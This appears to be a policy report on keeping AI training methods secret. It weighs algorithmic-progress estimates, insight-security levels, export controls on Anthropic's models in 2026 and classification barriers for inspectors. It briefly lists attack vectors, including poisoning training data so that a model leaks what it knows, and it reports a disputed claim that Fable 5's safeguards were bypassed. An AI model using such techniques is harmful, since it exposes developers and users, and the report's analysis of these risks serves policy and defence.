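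Estimates of algorithmic progress give some idea of how valuable secret training methods are. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, because each benchmark becomes too easy within a few years. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

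A paper summarized in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a statistical model to 1,324 benchmark scores and found that the best AI models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It then used data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing. According to the summary, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 had put the figure at about three.

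*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher range, 16 to 60 times a year. The estimate tracks the least compute that any developer has used to match a given capability. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes the later models look like bigger advances than they were. The objection seems right as a criticism of the figure for the frontier, but the higher range may still be relevant for a rival trying to catch up.

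None of these figures shows how much of the progress came from secrets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large share of past gains to two advances that Google researchers published, the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data.

The estimates do allow a rough calculation of how long a rival would take to catch up. If a secret technique cuts the compute needed for a given model by a factor of k, and a rival without it improves its own efficiency g-fold each year, the rival closes the gap after t = ln k / ln g years.

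| Saving from the secret technique | Rival improves 3-fold a year | Rival improves 6-fold a year | Rival improves 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months |

These times could be too short, because the measured rates partly reflect ideas that rivals read in papers or stole, and strict secrecy would lower those rates. They could also be too long, since a rival might rediscover the technique or buy more chips. And the formula doesn't work for a technique that makes a new kind of model possible instead of making an old kind cheaper. Even so, it suggests that an ordinary improvement gives a lead of months. That lead may be worth having in a race, but it does little to keep a dangerous method out of everyone's hands.

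### What it would take to keep the secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out in detail what protecting algorithmic insights would involve. They consulted 20 experts through a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten through written worksheets, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strength and how well each defence would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where the defences were too weak or stronger than necessary.

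The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, meaning ways to obtain an insight without permission. RAND had already identified 38 of them in a 2024 study of model weights. The six new ones mostly exploit the fact that people can see, hear or remember an insight:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing out information in a friendly conversation
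- learning from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows

The experts worried most about attacks through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

To match these threats, the study describes five insight security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

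| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security and monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Encryption, staff training and informal need-to-know sharing |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices, monitoring of staff |
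| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Separately encrypted compartments, isolated networks, shielded rooms |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Physically separate compartments, cleared staff, no remote work |

A company cannot lock its insights away in one place, so compartments are the main way to protect them. They divide the training recipe among groups so that few people know all of it and one spy or stolen password exposes only part of it.

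Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, she gets a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. At level 3, the company logs the transfer, and at level 4, two people must approve it and her copy carries a mark that identifies her. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary before it goes to her building on a removable drive.

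From level 2 upwards, Chen gets an answer she can use without seeing the recipe. An inspector could ask for the same kind of summary. Chen can assume her colleagues want to tell her the truth, but an inspector has to allow for the possibility that the people answering don't.

The top two levels would change how a lab works. At level 4, employees need approval for foreign travel, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and go through screening when they leave secure areas. They can work remotely only from a few approved places and can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. At level 5, remote work on insights ends, and some staff might have to live on site. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which is a serious problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The rules hold even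 when a system fails and an exception would fix it.

Level 5 also restricts certain insights to people cleared by a single country and bars routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A lab that followed it strictly could not show those insights to an international inspectorate.

The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justify the disruption. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded rooms and similar physical measures were essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worthwhile. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the study is better evidence about attacks than about how much research a lab would lose.

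Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve protection, and they do not recommend classification. The difference between protection and classification matters to an inspector, because a company could reach level 3 voluntarily and still be legally free to show an auditor its whole recipe.

### Rediscovery, leaks and lost research

Secrecy achieves little if other people find the same method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its reinforcement learning method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent, but withholding the method still gave OpenAI a lead of only about four months.

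Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She told the senators that Chinese AI scientists are innovative, though she also gave examples of theft and copying. Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million interactions to collect its models' answers as training material. Classifying Anthropic's training method would not stop this, because the companies collected the answers by using the product.

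The risk of employees leaking secrets is a better argument for classification. Toner noted that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to a new employer. Classification would let the government threaten leakers with prison, which a company can't do. But Toner also stressed how much American AI owes to foreign nationals, and a strict clearance system would exclude many of them. Some would probably take their knowledge to another country's lab.

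Secrecy can also slow safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers later used to make language models more helpful and better behaved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had stolen the idea before publication could have improved every later model it trained. A government might therefore have wanted to classify it. If one had, other developers would have lacked a basic way to control their models, and outside researchers could not have studied the method's flaws.

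Aschenbrenner would answer that a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work. This is true if the leader spends the time that way, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did.

Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser makes a related case about the labs' recent discoveries in cryptography (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that others have time to repair their systems. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

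Her argument applies to training methods only in part. The discoveries she discusses are about encryption, and a mathematician anywhere might make them with a modest computer. Someone who rediscovers a training method still needs the chips to test it at scale. That should slow small groups, but probably not a large Chinese company.

### The cryptographers' review of 1980

The United States has tried asking civilian researchers to hold back sensitive mathematics. In the late 1970s, academics were making rapid progress in cryptography, which until then had been done largely by intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared that the academics' papers would help foreign governments protect their own messages or break American ones. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months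 after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980, and in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons where possible, but neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage the research and that the NSA could do its job without them.

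Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. The arrangement gave the NSA early notice of new work and spared both sides a fight over legislation, but it did not keep the field secret. The central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, had been in print since 1976, and researchers in other countries had no reason to take part. Twenty years later, after an open international competition, the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians as its new encryption standard, and the NSA then approved it for classified information.

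Secrets inside governments and companies lasted longer, though some lasted much longer than others. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised what is now called RSA encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977. IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. The first secret lasted four years and the second around sixteen, and it is hard to see how an official in 1974 could have predicted which would last longer.

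Unlike the cryptographers of 1980, AI companies already withhold their best methods, so a voluntary review of papers would find little to withhold. Compulsory secrecy could do more, but it would mainly stop labs from explaining their methods to auditors, allied governments and each other.

### Questions to ask about a single technique

A government that wants to keep a technique secret should first say how much time it expects to gain. That depends on how many people know the technique, whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model, and how close others are to finding it. An official who can't estimate this, even roughly, has a weak case. The estimate should also determine when the secrecy expires. The default period under Executive Order 13526 is ten years, more than twice the longest lead in the table above.

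An inspector should then ask whether the technique is relevant to compliance, since many valuable ones are not. For example, a method of training with less precise numbers can save a lot of memory, but it works equally well for a chemistry model and a laboratory agent. Under a tool-only rule, the developer could therefore keep it secret without obstructing the inspection. A reward that scores a whole chain of actions is relevant because it is part of what makes the training agentic.

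Toner's testimony is only partly reassuring on this point. She lists information that governments and the public most need, including test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue and the extent to which AI is automating AI research, and observes that it overlaps very little with trade secrets. But her list leaves out training recipes, which she counts as more sensitive, and an inspector enforcing a tool-only rule needs at least part of the recipe.

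If a technique does bear on compliance, the remaining question is whether the developer can disclose the relevant part without the rest. Often it can, as with the checklist reward in *CM2*. The disclosed part also has to bear on the rule being checked. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve of the company's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and the curve reveals little about the training method. However, it can't help check compliance with a tool-only rule, because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

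Publishing a conclusion without its evidence has a drawback too, because readers can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example involving company secrecy, not classification. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence and publish its main conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of this evidence was hard even to describe without giving it away. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers had to trust its judgement about what that material showed.

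For some techniques, an inspector cannot check compliance without learning the secret method. For example, a lab might find a way to cut an agent's long tasks into thousands of one-step exercises, train on each separately and still end up with an agent. Its records would show single answers and single scores, like those of the chemistry model. Only someone who understood the method would know that the exercises add up to agentic training. A summary would not be enough, so the government would have to show the inspector the method or accept that it could not enforce the rule against that lab.

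## How export controls shut out foreign inspectors, and what would readmit them

An export control on a training recipe would shut out foreign inspectors but not American ones. The US government has not publicly imposed one. But in 2026 it twice kept foreign testers away from American models, by a legal order in June and a request in September. A similar order or request could keep a foreign inspector from seeing training records.

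### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company had limited the release of Mythos because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's civilian tester of AI models, had helped to check Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

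Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story, the company needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered the British testers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

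He relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a story Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries under US embargo or similar restrictions.

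Britain is not one of those countries. Commerce had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly before this one, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. News reports identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific program and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

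Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The law professor Théodore Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right about the motive, but a British tester who had worked on Fable's safeguards in May still could not open the model in June.

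Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while a British government tester could not, which suggests that access by then depended more on whether a person's employer was listed than on nationality. Fable 5 remained under the full restriction.

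On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

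In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Readmitting even one foreigner could therefore require approval from all three as well as from the Commerce Department, which had shut foreigners out on its own.

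Five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy of the process in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) of 3 August. They asked the administration which legal powers it would use in future, whether independent experts could help assess models, how it would avoid cutting off allied users, and how a company could appeal. All four questions would matter as much to an inspector of training.

### The September request about British testers

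On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

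Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a model it had made available only to a set of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House did not need a legal order, because UK AISI had no legal right to the models and companies had let it test them voluntarily. A request like this can be harder for an inspector to deal with than a formal control. There is no licence to apply for and no published rule to challenge, and the company can truthfully say the decision was its own. The company also has a strong reason to agree. Kessler had told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

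The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters relayed the report without getting a comment from the White House or the companies (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), British ministers were preparing around the same time to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

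British testing has resumed for at least one company. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. The restriction was public for less than three weeks, but it mattered because Mythos 5.1 had gone to customers without a British test.

### Why a recipe is easier to control than access to a model

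Lutnick's letter has a legal weakness, because someone who only uses a model probably receives no technology. A letter about a training recipe would mostly avoid that problem.

BIS had taken this view of ordinary cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on its website. It did not treat remote use as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reasons that the House would not have needed the bill if existing law already covered remote use.

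One of the government's two possible replies is that enough access eventually gives the technology away through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code that people wrote. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring access to a chatbot under the rule.

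Rozenshtein has raised the other reply, that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, such as instructions for using a hacking tool on the control list. This is more promising, but it would justify controlling only those answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for ordinary uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court probably had little reason to decide whether it had. The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users.

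None of this helps much with a training recipe. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code, as well as oral or written exchanges of either. A foreign inspector who reads the training code and asks the engineers how it works is doing both. Mayer Brown also objected that Lutnick had not identified any controlled item that people needed the two models to develop, produce or use. For a recipe, the corresponding item is obviously the model, since people need the recipe to develop it.

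| What a foreign person receives | Is it a release of technology or source code? |
|---|---|
| A model's answers over the internet | Probably not, on the reasoning of BIS's earlier opinions |
| A copy of the model's weights | Probably, since the weights are the model itself |
| The program that runs the training | Yes, because it is source code |
| An engineer's detailed account of how the reward works | Yes, if it would help someone train the model |
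| Confirmation that the reward scores a whole chain of actions | Probably not, because it reveals too little |

A release needs a licence only if the government has controlled the recipe. If it has, the last row of the table is the most useful to an inspector under a tool-only rule, because it suggests that a foreigner could lawfully receive the answer to the main compliance question, though not the evidence for it.

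### An invented team of twelve

In a hypothetical case, an international inspectorate sends twelve people to a laboratory in California to find out whether a training run produced an autonomous agent. Four are US citizens, and one is a French citizen with US permanent residence. The other seven are two Britons, two French citizens, a German, a Japanese and a Brazilian, none of whom has US residence, asylum or refugee status.

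| Inspectors | No control | Worldwide licence rule like June's | Classified recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US citizens | May read it | May read it | Only those with a clearance and a need to know |
| One US permanent resident | May read it | May read it | No |
| Seven other foreign nationals | May read it | Not without a licence | No |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 4 at most |

Export control removes seven members from the team, and the team may lose essential skills with them. The inspectorate presumably chose people for their skills, so if the German is the only specialist in reinforcement learning, the remaining five may not understand what they are reading. They can't ask her for help, because describing the training code to her, even in casual conversation, would also be a release.

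The five would also have to do their reading in the United States. A rule that covers every destination would bar them from taking the recipe to the inspectorate's headquarters abroad or describing it in detail in their report. The inspectorate itself counts as a foreign person, since the regulations apply that term to foreign governments and international organisations as well as individuals. The five may tell it their conclusions but must be careful about explaining their reasons.

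The team could still carry out an inspection without a licence. The American members could read the recipe and answer questions that the whole team had agreed in advance, such as whether the model used tools during training and how many actions it took in each episode. The other seven would have to trust their answers. Inspectors from a rival country would probably refuse, since an international team is meant to avoid relying on nationals of the country it inspects.

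### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

The European Union has the clearest legal claim to see an American training recipe. Article 91 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, and RUSI notes that the office may bring in independent experts. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

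The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act extend to training. The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. The Commission can ask for that documentation and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. To evaluate a model, it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

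Suppose Commerce sends a developer a letter like June's about its recipe, and a month later the AI Office asks for the same recipe. American law would not excuse the developer from answering. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states in its introduction that complying with the American rules does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. The AI Act has no exemption for companies whose own governments forbid them to answer, although the Commission must consider the circumstances when it sets a fine.

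If there were no way to satisfy both, the developer would almost certainly obey American law. Under the AI Act the company risks a fine, while an employee who wilfully breaches American export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. But the developer has several options to try first.

The developer could begin by answering in general terms. Much of the required documentation, such as the broad training method and the aims of the design, may be too general to count as controlled technology. The American rules also exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions" and anything the developer has already published. The conflict would probably start when the AI Office asked for the training code or the exact reward.

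At that point the developer could apply for a licence and show the application to the AI Office as proof of good faith. It could also suggest that the Commission appoint an American expert under Article 92, who would read the code in California and send the Commission only conclusions. That would probably satisfy export law if the conclusions did not explain how to train the model, but the Commission would have to accept a report whose evidence it could not check.

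Where the developer invented the recipe also matters. The American rules cover technology in the United States and American technology anywhere. If engineers in a company's Paris office developed a recipe and kept it there, that copy may fall outside the rules, unless they built it partly on controlled American technology. For a transfer to Brussels, the rules allow the American part to make up as much as 25% of the total value, but the company has to file a report before relying on this allowance. It is unclear how anyone would calculate the American share of a training recipe's value.

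If everything else failed, the developer could delay the model's European launch or withdraw it from the EU. In theory it could also publish the training recipe, because export controls don't cover published technology. But publishing would give the recipe to the Chinese government and every competitor as well as to EU regulators, so no company is likely to do it.

### What would readmit foreign inspectors

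A developer can apply for a licence to show its recipe to particular foreign inspectors, but the licensing system is poorly suited to inspections. If a control rests on section 744.22, as June's did, BIS reviews each application with a presumption of denial. That presumption was meant for customers connected to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but it would also apply to a French civil servant. Officials can take up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and many training runs finish sooner.

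The developer usually files the export license application, so a developer that doesn't want to be inspected can apply late, describe the inspection poorly and blame the government for the delay. An inspectorate should therefore insist on seeing the application and the date the Bureau of Industry and Security received it.

In June the fastest way back was the annex to Lutnick's second letter. Two weeks after the ban, he used it to readmit all the foreign employees of the organisations it named at once. If Commerce named the hypothetical inspectorate in the same way, all seven excluded members could return without separate licences. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Inspectors who can lose their access overnight have a reason to be lenient with the government that grants it, particularly when they are checking one of its contractors.

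Agreements between allies would be harder to revoke, but the existing ones are weak or do not cover this case. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint testing of AI models in April 2024. It bound neither government and did not prevent the June order or the September request. Also in April 2024, Commerce removed many of its licence requirements for Britain and Australia under AUKUS, the three countries' defence partnership. Those changes concerned items on the control list, so they gave no protection against a letter based on the risk of diversion. Even a well-drafted agreement with Britain alone would bring back only two of the seven inspectors.

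A standing licence exception would be better, and the United States already has one for inspectors in other fields. License Exception GOV lets exporters send controlled items to certain governments and international bodies without applying for a licence each time, according to the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, as in force on 8 June 2026.

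One part of the exception covers the agencies of "cooperating governments", which include Britain, France, Germany and Japan. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments. The regulation gives the European Space Agency as an example of a body that can qualify and the United Nations as one that cannot. Brazil is not a cooperating government, so this part would not cover an AI inspectorate with Brazil as a member, even for the Britons and the German.

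The provision for nuclear safeguards is also of limited use, because it allows only commodities and software to be exported to the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom. Inspectors can receive equipment for their work, but sharing technical knowledge with them requires a licence or permission under another rule. An AI version would let a developer give foreign inspectors a program for analysing training logs, but not an explanation of the training.

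The provision for chemical weapons comes much closer to what AI inspectors would need. It authorises in advance the export of controlled technology relating to a site that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects. That expressly includes what foreign members of the team learn by looking at equipment and what people tell them, in the United States or abroad. It also covers their later use of "personal knowledge or technical experience" acquired in the United States. The government therefore accepted that inspectors would carry secrets away in their heads, which is what the security official fears.

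The chemical provision has limits that would be sensible for AI too. Confidential business information must stay protected. Inspectors may not use the exception to take samples out of the country, which for AI might mean they could read training logs on site but not copy them.

Still, an identical exception for AI would not have helped against the June letter. In BIS's text, section 744.22 rules out every licence exception except the one part of GOV that covers the US government's own activities. Commerce would have to amend this section as well, or a single letter could shut the inspectors out again.

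The surviving part of the exception may also allow foreign inspectors access. It covers exports that an American agency makes to carry out a programme with foreign governments or international organisations, if the programme is authorised by law and under the president's control. On this basis, CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, could perhaps run joint inspections with British officials and show them the recipe itself. It could not simply forward a package on the developer's behalf, because the exception excludes agencies acting only as go-betweens. It is also unclear whether the exception would lift a control based on the emerging-technology power, Lutnick's other ground in June.

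BIS could write a licence exception for AI inspectors without Congress, but the inspectorate would have to be created first. The chemical-weapons organisation has a treaty that defines its powers and binds its staff to confidentiality, and AI has no equivalent. BIS can also suspend any licence exception without notice, so only a statute, or a treaty that Congress had written into American law, would prevent a future Commerce Secretary from ending the inspectors' access during an inspection.

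## How classification shuts out civilian inspectors, and what would readmit them

An American inspector who is allowed to read a training recipe under export law can still lose access if the government classifies the recipe. The agency that holds classified information decides who has a need to know it, so an agency with a secret training programme has a lot of influence over who inspects that programme.

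No public measure has classified AI training methods as a category. In 2026, however, the government classified its tests of AI models, kept the rules for those tests private and asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Civilian overseers lost a good deal of access in the process, and an inspector of training would probably face the same obstacles.

### What each inspector may still do

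Suppose a federal agency classifies a training run. Six kinds of domestic inspector might want to examine it.

| Inspector | Enter | Take notes | Consult colleagues | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agency | With clearances, if the agency running the project accepts a need to know | Yes, but the notes are classified | Only cleared colleagues with the same need to know | After a security review |
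| State regulator | Only with a federal sponsor | As above | Seldom, since few state staff have clearances | After a federal review |
| Private auditor | Only under a classified contract | On approved premises | Cleared members of the same team | If the contracting agency agrees |
| Academic | Rarely, usually as a government adviser | On approved premises | Other cleared advisers | After a security review |
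| Federal judge | No clearance needed, but only in a lawsuit | Yes, in secure storage | Cleared clerks | An opinion without the secret parts |
| Member of Congress | No clearance needed, but the executive branch controls many briefings | Sometimes not | Cleared committee staff, if the briefing's terms allow | Through a committee vote, or in a speech in Congress |

Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and applicants need a federal agency or cleared contractor to sponsor them. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. In 2024 and 2025 a Top Secret clearance typically took most of a year and a Secret clearance several months. Many training runs would be over by then, although an interim clearance could come sooner. An applicant can appeal a refusal within the executive branch, but courts have rarely questioned such refusals since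 *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

The rules on notes are a bigger obstacle than they may seem. A federal inspector who copies or paraphrases a classified log creates another classified document. She has to mark it, lock it in an approved safe and write her report on an approved computer. The agency can also require her to get permission before sharing a document, or put the whole project in a special access programme with its own list of readers. If her office's only specialist in reinforcement learning isn't on the list, she can't ask him what one of the project's rewards does.

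State regulators usually get clearances no higher than Secret, and Congress can stop them from investigating on their own. In 2006 officials in several states, including New Jersey and Maine, tried to find out whether phone companies had given customers' records to the NSA. The federal government sued to stop them. A judge refused at first to block the investigations, but in 2008 Congress barred states from investigating phone companies' help to intelligence agencies. The federal government might also block a state that tried to enforce its AI laws against a secret federal project.

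To get access, a private auditing firm needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it in connection with a particular classified contract, so it may depend on the organisation it audits, or on that organisation's customer, for access. Academics have a similar problem, and many universities refuse classified research because students and foreign colleagues could not take part. One exception is JASON, a group made up mostly of university scientists that has advised the Pentagon since 1960 and has published some of its reports. But JASON works at the government's request and has no right to inspect anything.

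Judges have more independence, but they can't search for forbidden training runs themselves. Someone has to bring a case, and in a civil case the government may claim the state secrets privilege. Criminal courts have a better arrangement because the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge accept an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, provided the defendant can still mount a fair defence. An inspection law could adapt that test, allowing a summary only if readers can still use it to judge the inspectors' verdict.

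Members of Congress can have access to classified information without being able to assess it. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret NSA surveillance programme and barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate what he had heard, and he would have had at least as much trouble with an AI training log.

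The Constitution bars the prosecution of members who read out secrets in Congress, though their colleagues can still punish them. The intelligence committees also have procedures for publishing secrets, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee used its procedure in 2018 to release a memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The president declassified the memo, so the committee never had to test the power to publish over his objection.

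### The classified tests of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help select those partners. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

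All of this is in the published order, which covers models and their cyber capabilities but gives no one a right to see how a developer trained a model. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns participating companies to expect more probing questions about model design, training data and safety tests. The NSA might therefore learn details of a model's design and training that a civilian inspector never sees.

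The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. The decision to withhold the rules of the voluntary review came two months later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who described the decision and said that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners.

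Some of the rules leaked anyway. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings, who said that a covered model must be closed-source and state of the art and pose a national security risk. They also said that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" and left out open models, whose weights anyone can download. If they are right, a developer could avoid review of a dangerous model by releasing its weights to the public.

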